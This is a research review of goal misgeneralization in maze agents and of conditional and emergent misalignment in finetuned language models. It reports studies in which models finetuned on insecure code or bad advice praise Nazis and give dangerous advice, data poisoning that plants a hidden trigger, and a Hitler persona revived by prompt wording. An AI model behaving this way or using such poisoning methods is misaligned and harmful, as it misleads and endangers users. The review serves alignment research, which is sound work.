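An agent that sometimes goes to crosses and sometimes to rings may have a single goal and make mistakes. If so, only features of the maze that make mistakes more likely should predict its choice.

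Alternatively, the agent may always value both objects and choose between them based on which is easier to reach. Suppose a cross is worth 1, a ring is worth 0.8, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent takes the ring whenever it is more than two steps closer. Its choices vary from maze to maze and are perfectly predictable, but its values never change. Predicting an agent's choices from features of the maze therefore does not show that it has a context-dependent goal. A better test is to leave both objects where they are and change only the background.

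An agent's choice of goal can also look random when it depends on a context that nobody has recorded. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) studied a simple environment where only some goals could be specified through explicit conditioning, an input that indicates which goal to pursue. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choices were "often inexplicable". Dorn and colleagues propose that subtle features of the environment act as an unintended goal input, which they call implicit goal conditioning. This is plausible, but random errors would also produce inexplicable choices. To support the hypothesis, researchers would have to identify such a feature and show that changing it alone changes the agent's goal.

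### Cheese or corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* describes a search for such features in one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the top right corner, and occasionally to neither.

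The researchers sampled 10,000 new mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside its usual region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a "decision square". The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be 71.4% accurate. A regression on three distances was 82.4% accurate. The table shows the coefficient for each distance. A negative coefficient means the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when that distance was longer.

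| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, in a straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The third distance would not affect an agent whose decisions depended only on the length of its route. The researchers conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. However, this effect is the least stable of the three. Its coefficient was positive (0.523) in a regression with six distances, and it was zero or positive in four of 13 agents trained with usual regions of different sizes. The other two coefficients were negative in all 13.

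A fixed mixture of goals could explain the largest effect, although the researchers describe these results as evidence of multiple context-dependent goals. Suppose cheese adds 0.6 to the value of a square, and each square of distance from the corner subtracts 0.05. The corner is then worth 0, so the agent prefers the cheese if it is less than 12 squares from the corner. The agent seems to switch goals, although its values are additive and never change. This would also explain why the distance from the decision square to the corner did not help to predict the choice on its own. That distance should matter if the agent were comparing the lengths of the two routes. The regression had no interaction terms, so it could not test whether one feature changed how much another mattered.

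The researchers also examined the network's activity about halfway through, where it forms 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. They identified by eye 11 channels that were active at the location of the cheese, and replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly affect behaviour through the location of the cheese, but they seem to carry some other information too.

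Raising a single number in one of these channels often made the agent go to the corresponding place in the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner, and the agent ignored some of these edits just as it ignores some real cheese. This suggests that the channels pass the cheese's location to the rest of the network, and that later layers determine whether the agent pursues it. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network probably encode its location too.

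In another experiment, the researchers recorded how the cheese changed the network's activity. When they subtracted that change, the agent often behaved as if there were no cheese. They also computed a change that, when added, made the agent more likely to go to the top right corner. Making both edits at once produced both effects, as we would expect if the cheese and the corner attract the agent independently. But adding the cheese change did not make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner change did not make it avoid the corner, so the later layers must do more than add up the two attractions.

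### Bad behaviour with and without a cue

Language models can show a similar ambiguity after finetuning. In emergent misalignment, a model finetuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original example, in which models finetuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Every training example involved code, so the data fitted both "behave badly" and "behave badly when code is involved".

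The finetuned models learned both general misalignment and misalignment tied to context. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers to 20% of unrelated questions, and to 65% when the researchers changed the prompts to evoke coding. Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional misalignment" for misalignment that appears only with such a cue. They suggest that finetuning changes how a model behaves both in general and in particular contexts, and that common remedies mainly remove the general change.

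They tested this by mixing insecure code with ordinary chat. *ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) studied a similar problem in Qwen2.5-7B after finetuning it on bad security, legal or medical advice. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions. The coding cues made the prompt resemble a coding task, and the medical cues were single sentences about the user's situation.

| Finetuning data | Model | Without a cue | With a cue |
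|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | GPT-4o | 20% | 65% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 75.3% |
| Bad medical advice and good answers to general requests | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.6% | 58.2% |
| The same, with training contexts added to some of the general requests | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0% | 12.8% |

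Mixing even a small amount of ordinary chat into the training data made GPT-4o look almost harmless without a cue, so a test without cues would have missed most of the problem. Training on ordinary chat after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two. After 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the coding cue, mostly to two of the eight questions.

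The context can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes were harmful and all others were safe. When 20% of the recipes were harmful, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, compared with 0% for a road trip. Most of the training recipes were safe, which encouraged the model to learn "behave badly when fish are involved". It then applied this rule to conversations about fishing that had nothing to do with recipes.

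### What ties the behaviour to the context

Adding clean data can strengthen the link between a context and a behavior. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained models on "poisoned" examples that all contained the same trigger, such as the name Michael. In one experiment, a copy of Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer in German, wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that such data can pass a trait from one copy of a model to another. A model finetuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that a copy without the instruction had written for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

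The effect also occurs without this unusual way of passing on a trait. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier to label the digits 0 to 4 as 7 if they had a white patch in the corner. They tested the patch on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which the classifier had seen only without a patch and with correct labels. It labelled 9.8% of these patched digits as 7. Adding unpatched, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%.

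They explain this with a simple regression model in which the task and the trigger divide the credit, much as colour and shape do in the kernel models. Suppose the task accounts for 0.8 of the code, the trigger for 0.1 and their combination for 0.1, and a poisoned example has a value of 1. The trigger alone is then worth only 0.1. Now add a clean example, which contains the task without the trigger and has a value of 0. The task can no longer take any credit, so the trigger and the combination share all of it and the trigger is worth 0.5. The clean data makes the trigger five times as powerful in unrelated conversations. (These numbers are invented.)

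In a regression that penalizes large weights, this shift requires many clean examples, and the trigger gains much credit only if there are enough poisoned ones. The experiments match both predictions. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and it was zero when all or none were. But clean data is not always necessary, since Gemma-3-4b-it, another small model, reached 74% in one run with 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones.

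The mixtures with ordinary chat don't contradict this, although more insecure code in those mixtures led to more misaligned answers under the coding cue. Clarke and colleagues found the strongest effect when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones but lacked the trigger. Ordinary chat differs from insecure code in almost every way, so mixing it in does little to isolate which part of a coding prompt the behavior should be linked to.

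Mai and Kaczér show that clean data can also weaken the link between context and misalignment if some of it contains cues from that context. Their general requests with good answers never mentioned the topic of the bad advice, so the topic still perfectly predicted bad answers. They replaced half of these requests with copies of the other half, adding a sentence from the finetuning prompts to the start or end of each copy, such as a description of the user's situation, and keeping the good answers. On prompts with a cue, misaligned answers fell from 18.9% to 2.6% for security, from 41.9% to 6.1% for law and from 58.2% to 12.8% for medicine. When users asked for advice on the finetuning topic, the models still gave bad advice at least 92.9% of the time.

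This is the language-model version of adding mazes with red lines. The models had learned something closer to "give bad advice when asked for advice on this topic", the narrow behaviour the data showed. Copies of the same requests without an added sentence did not help. Copies with sentences from everyday conversations gave about three quarters of the benefit, so the models mostly needed examples showing that a description of the user's situation does not call for a bad answer.

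The effect of the clean data is clearer in the odds of a misaligned answer than in the percentages. For the models finetuned only on bad advice, a cue multiplied the odds by three to six. Adding general requests with good answers raised this factor to between 12 and 24, and adding the contexts lowered it to between two and four. The general requests reduced misalignment overall but made it depend more on the cue. These factors are rough because the questions with and without cues were not identical, and about 40% of the cued answers from models without clean data were incoherent and did not count.

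### Instructions as contexts

Developers sometimes create a context deliberately. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction during training that requests or excuses the bad behaviour, then remove it after training. They hope the model will associate the behaviour with the instruction rather than learn it as a general tendency.

Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation on GPT-4.1 with data that teaches a model to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a prompt has a particular format. Without inoculation, the finetuned models gave his name as their own 31% of the time in that format. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models, but the rate was close to 100% when the researchers included the training instruction again. That instruction asked for an unexpected character, yet an instruction never to adopt one also brought the persona back in many cases. The models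 had apparently learned to respond to the instruction's wording or form as well as its meaning. The effects of other instructions varied widely between models that differed only in their random seed. For one instruction, the rate ranged from 0% to 90%.

So a developer can't assume that the model will pick out the intended context. The same problem arose with the yellow line, where the agents relied on colour channels while the experimenters thought in terms of yellow.

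Inoculation worked better for GPT-4.1 when the model wrote its own training examples under the instruction. With the instruction, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own examples, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. This resembles blocking, because the instruction already produces the behaviour before training. However, training on its own examples did not substantially help Qwen3-32B.

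### Narrow and general solutions

Clean data explains why a model might learn a condition, but not why models trained only on insecure code misbehave so widely, since "write insecure code" would have fitted their data equally well. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Soligo and colleagues that broad and narrow misalignment correspond to different directions in a model's activations, and that finetuning produces the broad one by default. Mai and Kaczér describe the general solution as easier to reach than the narrow one.

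One possible reason is that pretrained models already represent something like a misaligned persona, so finetuning only has to strengthen it. A narrow solution also has to restrict the behaviour to one kind of request. In the kernel theory, a model learns large existing components faster than small ones, which would favour the general solution if the persona is a large component. This explanation extends the theory, and nobody has tested it in these models.

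In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for narrow solutions by finetuning one model on one domain with 29 different learning-rate schedules. None produced a model that fitted the training data at least as well and was better aligned on broad questions. The narrow solution thus seems hard to reach by changing the schedule alone, though a search on a single model can't rule out that some schedule would work. Mai and Kaczér's results show that changing the data can get a model much closer to it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the underlying cause is still disputed.

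Even the general solution is stronger on some prompts than on others. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared prompts by the activity they evoked in a model before finetuning. The further a prompt was from the finetuning data, the less misaligned the finetuned model's answer tended to be. This relationship was almost absent before finetuning (rank correlation −0.067), so the prompts alone don't explain it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the type of task mattered more than the subject. For instance, models finetuned on bad tutoring gave more misaligned answers to tutoring prompts, across a range of subjects, than models finetuned on bad critiques.

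"Behave badly" and "behave badly in this context" are therefore better seen as two ends of a range. A finetuned model's behaviour spreads to new prompts according to their similarity to the training prompts, as in a kernel model. Zhang and colleagues could use the activity that questions evoked before finetuning to predict how well aligned the model's answers would be afterwards. This comes closer than any of the maze experiments to predicting behaviour from a code, but their method uses overall similarity and does not separate additive from conjunctive components.

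However, these findings may not be robust. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment was very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Adding a few aligned examples seemed to remove it almost immediately, but largely because the answers in those examples differed in length from the rest.

### Conditional behaviour without a conjunctive code

None of these studies showed that the models had conjunctive codes, and conditional misalignment doesn't require them. The model is choosing between a normal answer and a misaligned one, so a cue only has to make the misaligned answer more likely. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer are −4 for an ordinary question (a rate of 1.8%). A medical cue that adds 3 raises the rate to 27%, and a request for medical advice that adds 6 instead raises it to 88%. These effects are purely additive, even though the model appears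 to misbehave only in medical contexts. The agent that stops seeking crosses on a grey background is a similar case.

The breadth of conditional misalignment is some evidence against a strongly conjunctive code. If training had tied the bad behaviour mainly to the combination of a coding context and a coding task, the behaviour would not have spread to questions about history or money whenever the prompt resembled code. In the earlier illustration, the trigger got half the credit because it was as strong as the combination. If the combination had been nine times as strong as the trigger, the trigger would have got a tenth.

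*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) offers an explanation of how misalignment spreads that also does not need conjunctive coding. Finetuning shifts the model's activations on the training prompts, and activations on prompts with similar activations shift similarly. On some of those other prompts, the shift activates a feature associated with misalignment, even if the training answers were harmless in their own context. It is less clear whether similar explanations apply to emergent misalignment in general, because *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature.

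There is some evidence that contexts and questions interact. In the experiments with insecure code and ordinary chat, Dubiński and colleagues found that increasing the share of code made misaligned answers more common on average under the coding cue, but for some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. If the extra code had only strengthened one tendency that applied equally to every question, all the rates would have risen together. But the interaction could arise anywhere between the prompt and the answer, so we can't infer from it how any particular layer encodes the context.

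Measuring the interaction directly would require all four combinations of context and request. This is difficult with medical advice because the request itself reveals that the topic is medical. Clarke and colleagues' image classifier would be a better place to start, since the patch can be added to any digit. Researchers could record the classifier's activity for digits from both groups, with and without the patch, and check whether the patch affects the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 less when the conjunctive component is larger.

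## Measuring conjunctive codes inside a policy

None of the maze experiments measured how a policy encodes colour, shape and their combination and then used the result to predict which object it would pursue. Measuring the encoding is fairly easy, because an experimenter can draw any object in any maze and read every unit's activity exactly, but showing that the policy uses the measured encoding is harder.

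### Splitting activity into parts

Brown and Young published their code, so their agents are a convenient place to start. Each agent sees a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, and the test objects come in four colours and six shapes. A researcher could measure an agent's code in four steps:

1. Generate a few hundred mazes and fix the positions of the agent and one object in each.
2. Draw each of the 24 objects in turn at the object's position, leaving everything else the same, and add one picture of the maze with no object.
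3. Run every picture through the network and record the activity in each layer. The agent doesn't have to move, and it never sees two objects at once.
4. Split the activity into parts for colour, shape and their combination.

For one unit in one maze, let *r*ᵢⱼ be the activity when the object has colour *i* and shape *j*. Then

*r*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *d*ᵢⱼ,

where *m* is the average over all 24 objects, *a*ᵢ is the average for colour *i* minus *m*, *b*ⱼ is the average for shape *j* minus *m*, and *d*ᵢⱼ is whatever remains. The researcher squares each of the last three parts, adds up the squares over all objects, units and mazes, and divides by the total. This gives the shares of colour, shape and the pair, which sum to 1. The share that an additive code can explain, often written *R*², is 1 minus the pair's share.

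Statisticians call this a two-way analysis of variance, and researchers already apply it to language models. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses the pair's share to test whether a model's activity is the sum of one part for the task and another for the current word or symbol. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) splits each layer's activity by three variables into three single parts, three pairs and one triple, then studies what the pairs and the triple do at different depths. The same split with colour, shape and background would suit a policy whose goal may change with context.

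The split has to happen within each maze, before averaging over mazes. In a convolutional layer, the activity an object evokes moves with the object, so averaging over many positions would blur most of it away.

The shares mean little without a baseline. If each of the 24 objects (four colours by six shapes) evoked an unrelated random pattern, the expected shares would be 3/23 for colour, 5/23 for shape and 15/23 (65%) for the pair, in proportion to their degrees of freedom. With two colours and two shapes, each share would be a third. A pair share of 40% is therefore well below the baseline for 24 objects but slightly above it for four.

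Two other baselines are the raw pixels and the same network before training. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that an untrained network can already encode many combinations. The proof covers a single layer of rectified units with random weights and many on-off inputs, only a few of which are on at once. If the layer is wide enough, a readout can recover whether any two chosen inputs are both on, with a small error. The readout gives a positive weight to units that the two inputs push in the same direction and a negative weight to the rest. A conjunctive component in a trained policy may therefore be left over from its random starting weights. Saving those weights lets the researcher measure what training changed.

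### A worked example

The following activities are invented examples for three units in an agent that has learned to reach a red cross. Each value is relative to the unit's activity in the same maze with no object.

| Object | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Red ring | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue cross | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Blue ring | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With two colours and two shapes, the colour, shape and pair parts of each unit are the coefficients *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ from the earlier four-object formula. For unit 1, the colour part is (8 + 6 − 2 − 0)/4 = 3.

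| | Colour | Shape | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of squares | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Share | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The additive *R*² is 0.8. Suppose that before training the sums of squares were 5.5, 1.5 and 3, giving shares of 0.55, 0.15 and 0.3. Training has then doubled the share of shape. The pair's share has fallen, but its sum of squares has grown from 3 to 4, because the objects now evoke stronger activity overall. Both the share and the sum of squares are worth recording, since a reader who saw only the share would think that the network had lost some of its conjunctive coding.

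We can make a forecast from this code by supposing that a readout starts with zero weights and learns only that the red cross is worth 1. In the kernel theory, the value of any other object is its similarity to the red cross divided by the red cross's similarity to itself. The red cross's similarity to itself is 8² + 4² + 6² = 116. Its similarity to the red ring is 8 × 6 = 48, to the blue cross 32 and to the blue ring 12. Dividing these by 116 gives values of 0.41, 0.28 and 0.10, so the forecast is that the agent will prefer the red ring to the blue cross.

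These shares match those of code 1 in the earlier red-cross illustration, but the values there were 0.5, 0.3 and 0. The values differ because the shares leave out how the parts are arranged. The colour parts of the three units form the list (3, 0, 1) and the shape parts form (1, 2, 1). The cosine between these lists is 0.52, so they partly align, and weights that raise the value of red objects also raise the value of crosses. A forecast should therefore use the full table of similarities, and a report of the shares should include the cosines.

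### Evidence from image encoders

The best evidence that such measures track generalization comes from image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves a theorem about these encoders and measures how additive real ones are.

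The theorem concerns objects with *k* features, each with two possible values. The encoder is fixed, and a linear readout is trained to predict every feature by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. The training set can be any subset with just over half of the feature combinations, or any one combination plus the *k* others that differ from it in a single feature. For coloured shapes with two colours and two shapes, both rules allow any three of the four objects.

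Uselis and colleagues then assume that generalization is perfect in two ways. First, after training on any allowed subset, the readout is correct for every feature of every combination. Second, it gives each picture exactly the same probabilities whichever allowed subset it trained on, which they call stability. Under these assumptions, the code must be additive and the directions for different features perpendicular, and the converse also holds.

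The proof relies on this kind of training ending at the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. Stability forces every training object to lie on the edge of that margin. Changing an object's colour then can't change its score for shape, so turning a ring into a cross must shift the activity by the same amount whether the object is red or blue.

Stability is a very strong assumption. A code with a small conjunctive component can violate it and still classify every new combination correctly, though with less confidence for some. The theorem therefore describes what perfectly consistent generalization requires, which is more than accurate generalization requires. It also doesn't apply to the yellow-line agents, because they saw only one of the four combinations (the theorem requires at least three) and were not trained to report colour and shape separately.

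Uselis and colleagues measured additivity in several families of pretrained encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from captioned pictures, and DINO, which learns from pictures alone. They used three datasets in which features such as shape, size and position vary systematically. To estimate each feature value's contribution, they averaged the activity over all pictures that shared that value, much as in the procedure above. Before computing *R*², they kept only the directions that their probes used and rescaled the activity so that a few strong directions could not dominate the result.

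| Measure | Pretrained encoders | Untrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Additive *R*² | 0.4–0.6 | 0.12–0.42 |
| Average cosine between directions for different features | 0.09–0.12 | 0.32 |

The *R*² ranges overlap because they cover different datasets, but every pretrained encoder scored above the untrained baseline. The encoders are clearly not fully additive. The variance that an additive fit misses is hard to interpret because it includes combinations of any number of features. One of the datasets has six features, so much of that variance could involve combinations of three or more.

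The researchers also fitted probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on combinations the probes had not seen. Encoders with a higher *R*² were consistently more accurate on the new combinations. This held when the share of combinations used for fitting ranged from 0.1% to 99.9%.

This is a correlation between models that differ in many ways. A better encoder could be both more additive and more accurate without one causing the other. Lippl and Stachenfeld's experiment with overlapping digits is stronger evidence of causation, because they changed the code of one type of network and generalization changed with it. Image encoders also only have to make information available, whereas a policy has to act on it. A policy's layers could encode a feature perfectly additively without that feature affecting its actions.

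### Language models encode XORs they don't seem to need

A probe can find a combination of features that a network has no apparent use for. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) discusses Marks's 2024 observation that probes on language models can often read out the XOR of two unrelated features.

The original experiments gave Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, true and false statements about the locations of cities. Half of the statements contained the word "not". The name Alice preceded half of them, and Bob preceded the rest. A linear probe on one middle layer could detect almost perfectly whether an input had exactly one of two features, the name Alice and the word "not". The model has no obvious use for this information. The result was the same for random text that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

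Probes might be able to read XORs by chance, since a large network contains so many units that some weighted sum of them may match almost anything. A test with shuffled weights counts against this. After the shuffle, probes could still read each single feature, but their accuracy on the XOR was no higher than 75%, which a probe can reach by predicting "yes" whenever either feature is present. Hänni and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict this result, because it concerns one very wide layer, not a deep language model with shuffled weights. In a small simulation with random networks, XORs became readable only when the input repeated the same features many times, so redundancy may matter as well as width.

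Other explanations involve what the model has learned. It may compute many combinations in its early layers because the ones that later layers will need aren't yet determined. It may compute each feature slightly differently when another is present, for instance because both rely on the same components, and a probe can detect this difference if it is systematic. It may also compute many useful features that are each weakly related to the XOR, which a probe can add up. These explanations are compatible, and it isn't clear how much each contributes.

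Newgas studied a much simpler network with a single layer of rectified units. It had 100 on-off inputs, three of which were on at a time, and learned to report for every pair of inputs whether both were on. Every trained unit responded to a broad mixture of inputs. For any two inputs, the units fell into four groups according to whether each input pushed them up or down. Weighting these groups suitably could produce any rule about the two inputs, including XOR. Training only the readout on top of a random first layer gave a similar pattern.

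XOR needed much larger weights, however. With the values Newgas gives as typical, the squared weights on the four groups sum to about 46 for a single input and 267 for XOR. A readout with small weights will therefore rely mainly on single features, even though XOR can also be read out. This may be why probes often work in new situations although XORs are easy to find.

### How an unrelated feature can break a probe

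Suppose a researcher fits a probe for truth using only statements without "not". In these statements, "true" and "true XOR negated" always have the same value, so the probe can use either and will generally use both. In negated statements, they have opposite values. As with the earlier shape decoder, the probe then performs at chance if both are equally strong in the code, and makes extra errors if the XOR is weaker.

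Probe results on Llama 2 fit this account. A truth probe trained on statements beginning with Alice worked well on statements beginning with Bob, but one trained on statements without negation did much worse on negated ones. The XOR of name and negation was also weaker than either feature alone. The single features appeared in the first and third main directions of the activity, and their XOR only from about the sixth onwards.

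*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses truth probes that failed on negated statements even after training on the corresponding positive statements and on other negative ones. The researchers who tested the probes concluded that the probes had probably found something that only correlated with truth in the training data. But a strong XOR component could cause the same failure in a model that does represent truth, so we can't tell from the failure alone which explanation is right.

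The same problem would affect probes on a policy. A probe for crosses fitted in mazes with black walls could fail in mazes with grey walls, even though wall colour was constant in the original data and so could not have correlated with anything. To prevent this, the researcher would need to vary every feature that might change later, which is impossible in general but manageable in a simple maze.

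If the background never changed in training, changing it could cause a memorization leak in the policy's own readout and weaken the agent's pursuit of crosses. This prediction extends a result about probes to an agent, and apparently no one has tested it.

### Encoded information and used information

A successful probe shows that the network's activity contains the information, but not that the rest of the network uses it. *Representation in large language models* points out that probes are still informative whether they succeed or fail, because success establishes at least a correlation and repeated failure is good evidence that the information is missing.

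A probe's success is weaker evidence about a model when the probe is powerful. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that a sufficiently flexible probe can memorize any set of answers, regardless of the model. One check is to train the probe on arbitrary labels as a control task. If it learns these as well as the real labels, its success on the real ones is little evidence about the model.

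Restricting probes to weighted sums reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because with only 24 objects and hundreds of units, a linear probe can usually separate the objects into any two groups. The shares are more useful here because they measure each component's size, not just whether a probe can detect it.

Even a probe with perfect accuracy on new examples can detect something irrelevant. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that probes on one layer of a language model distinguished three kinds of reasoning problem with 100% accuracy, but differences in the problems' format explained the whole result. The model's reasoning did not vary across the three kinds, and interventions on its activity confirmed that the differences the probes detected played no part in that reasoning.

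The size of a component is also a poor guide to its importance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two features of a list of 32 on-off inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on, which is XOR extended to four inputs. The networks computed both perfectly on new data. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

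Part of the gap came from the order of learning, since it narrowed when the networks learned the hard feature first. The rest arose because a network can compute a feature like XOR in several ways, such as "either but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Each way produces a different pattern of activity, so measuring only one pattern misses some of the relevant variance. The gap disappeared when the networks learned the hard feature first and the measurement included every pattern of its inputs.

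A pair share of 5% in a policy could therefore still determine what the policy does. Lampinen and colleagues changed the small component and showed that this affected the network's answers. They computed the average difference in activity between inputs with and without a feature, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. This could reverse the network's answer for either feature without affecting its answer for the other, unless the change was extremely large. Reversing the answer for the hard feature took a much smaller change than for the easy one.

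In their image experiments, where networks learned to report an object's colour, texture and shape, colour explained the most variance late in plain convolutional networks, and shape explained the most in residual networks. The maze agents show the opposite pattern, with plain convolutional networks mostly following shape and residual networks mostly following colour. The tasks were very different, but even within the image experiments, the residual networks' bias reversed when pictures contained three objects. Researchers therefore can't assume that the shares measured in one task hold in another, even for the same type of network.

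Lampinen and colleagues accept a pattern of activity as a representation only if a decoder can reliably recover the information from it and changing the pattern changes behaviour as expected. They give homomorphic encryption as an extreme case in which looking at patterns would be almost useless. It lets a computer calculate correctly with encrypted data without decrypting it, and the computer's internal states look meaningless to anyone without the key. Trained policies are unlikely to be this opaque, but the example shows why measurements of activity need to be combined with interventions.

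### Removing the pair component

For a policy, the natural intervention is to subtract *d*ᵢⱼ from the activity that an object evokes and let the rest of the network continue as usual. In the invented example, this changes only unit 3, whose activities become 4 for the red cross, 2 for the red ring, 2 for the blue cross and 0 for the blue ring. With the readout weights unchanged, the values are:

| Object | Original value | Value without the pair component |
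|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Red ring | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Blue cross | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Blue ring | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The red ring and the blue cross each gain 0.10, so the difference between them stays the same. This holds for any linear readout when there are two colours and two shapes, because the pair component is identical for the two partial matches. A cue-conflict test after the removal should therefore show the same preference between them, but the agent should reach one or the other more often and run out of time less often. A researcher who recorded only which object the agent preferred could wrongly conclude that the pair component had no effect.

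With four colours and six shapes, the pair component differs between objects, so removing it could change some preferences. A real policy's later layers are nonlinear and could rebuild the pair component from the colour and shape parts, so removing it from an early layer may have little effect even if the agent depends on it.

The test maze contains two objects, which complicates the edit. In a convolutional layer, the researcher can change the activity around each object separately, just as editing the cheese channels redirected the maze-solving agent. Later layers mix information from the whole picture, so their activity doesn't split neatly by object. The last convolutional layer is therefore probably the best place for the edit.

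The experiment also needs controls. Removing a random pattern of the same size would show whether any disturbance has the same effect. Replacing the colour part for red with the part for blue should make the agent treat a red ring more like a blue one, and if it doesn't, the method is failing for reasons unrelated to conjunctive coding. The edited activity should also stay within the range that real pictures produce, so a rectified unit, for example, should never be given negative activity.

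Interventions can also measure how far the combined effect of several features on behaviour differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) does this with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many features, few of which are active at once. It measures the fraction of the variation in behaviour that the best possible sum of single-feature effects doesn't explain, so a result of 0.05 means that the sum explains 95% of the variation. In a maze agent, a researcher could switch the colour, shape and pair parts on and off in random combinations and apply the same measure to the agent's preference for each action. This would reveal interactions that arise after the layer where the parts are switched, which the shares measured at that layer can't detect.

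### Forecasting each agent's choice

The most direct test of the idea is to measure each agent's code and write down a forecast of which goal the agent will pursue before putting it in a maze with conflicting cues. The forecast has to be more accurate than one based on training history alone, such as a forecast from Brown and Young's latent policy gradients.

Their model gives the same forecast for every agent with the same training history, so it can't explain why agents that differ only in their random seed choose differently. This limitation makes a clear test possible, because any success at predicting those differences must come from something other than the history.

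The experiment should therefore train many agents on a few goals. With an effort similar to Brown and Young's, a researcher could train 100 agents on each of three goals, such as a red cross, a red diamond and a yellow line. Agents usually give more weight to the cross shape than to red, and more to red than to the diamond shape. The yellow line is useful because agents with different seeds relied on different colour channels, so for that goal the researcher should split colour into its red and green channels. With 100 agents per goal, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.1, so a correlation of 0.3 between forecast and behaviour would be easy to detect.

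Before any agent meets two objects, the researcher would compute each object's similarity to the training goal in the last convolutional layer, relative to an empty maze. Dividing by the goal's similarity to itself gives a number *u*, and the object's forecast value is

*v* = *s* · *u* + *t*,

where *s* and *t* are the same for all agents. The constant *s* sets how strongly similarity affects choices, and *t* sets how readily agents pursue objects at all. The probability of reaching object 1 rather than object 2 or neither is then e^(*v*₁)/(1 + e^(*v*₁) + e^(*v*₂)). The researcher would fit *s* and *t* on a separate group of agents and choose the layer in the same way, since trying every layer on the final data would probably turn up one that worked by luck.

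Several rival forecasts would help to interpret the result:

- The training history alone, using latent policy gradients.
- The training history and the code together.
- The code of the same network before training.
- The additive part of the code, without the pair component.
- The agent's behaviour in mazes with a single unfamiliar object.

If the untrained code predicts choices as well as the trained one, the preference comes from the architecture and initial weights, and training mostly preserves it. If single-object behaviour predicts choices better than the code does, measuring the code may still help explain a preference but isn't the best way to predict it.

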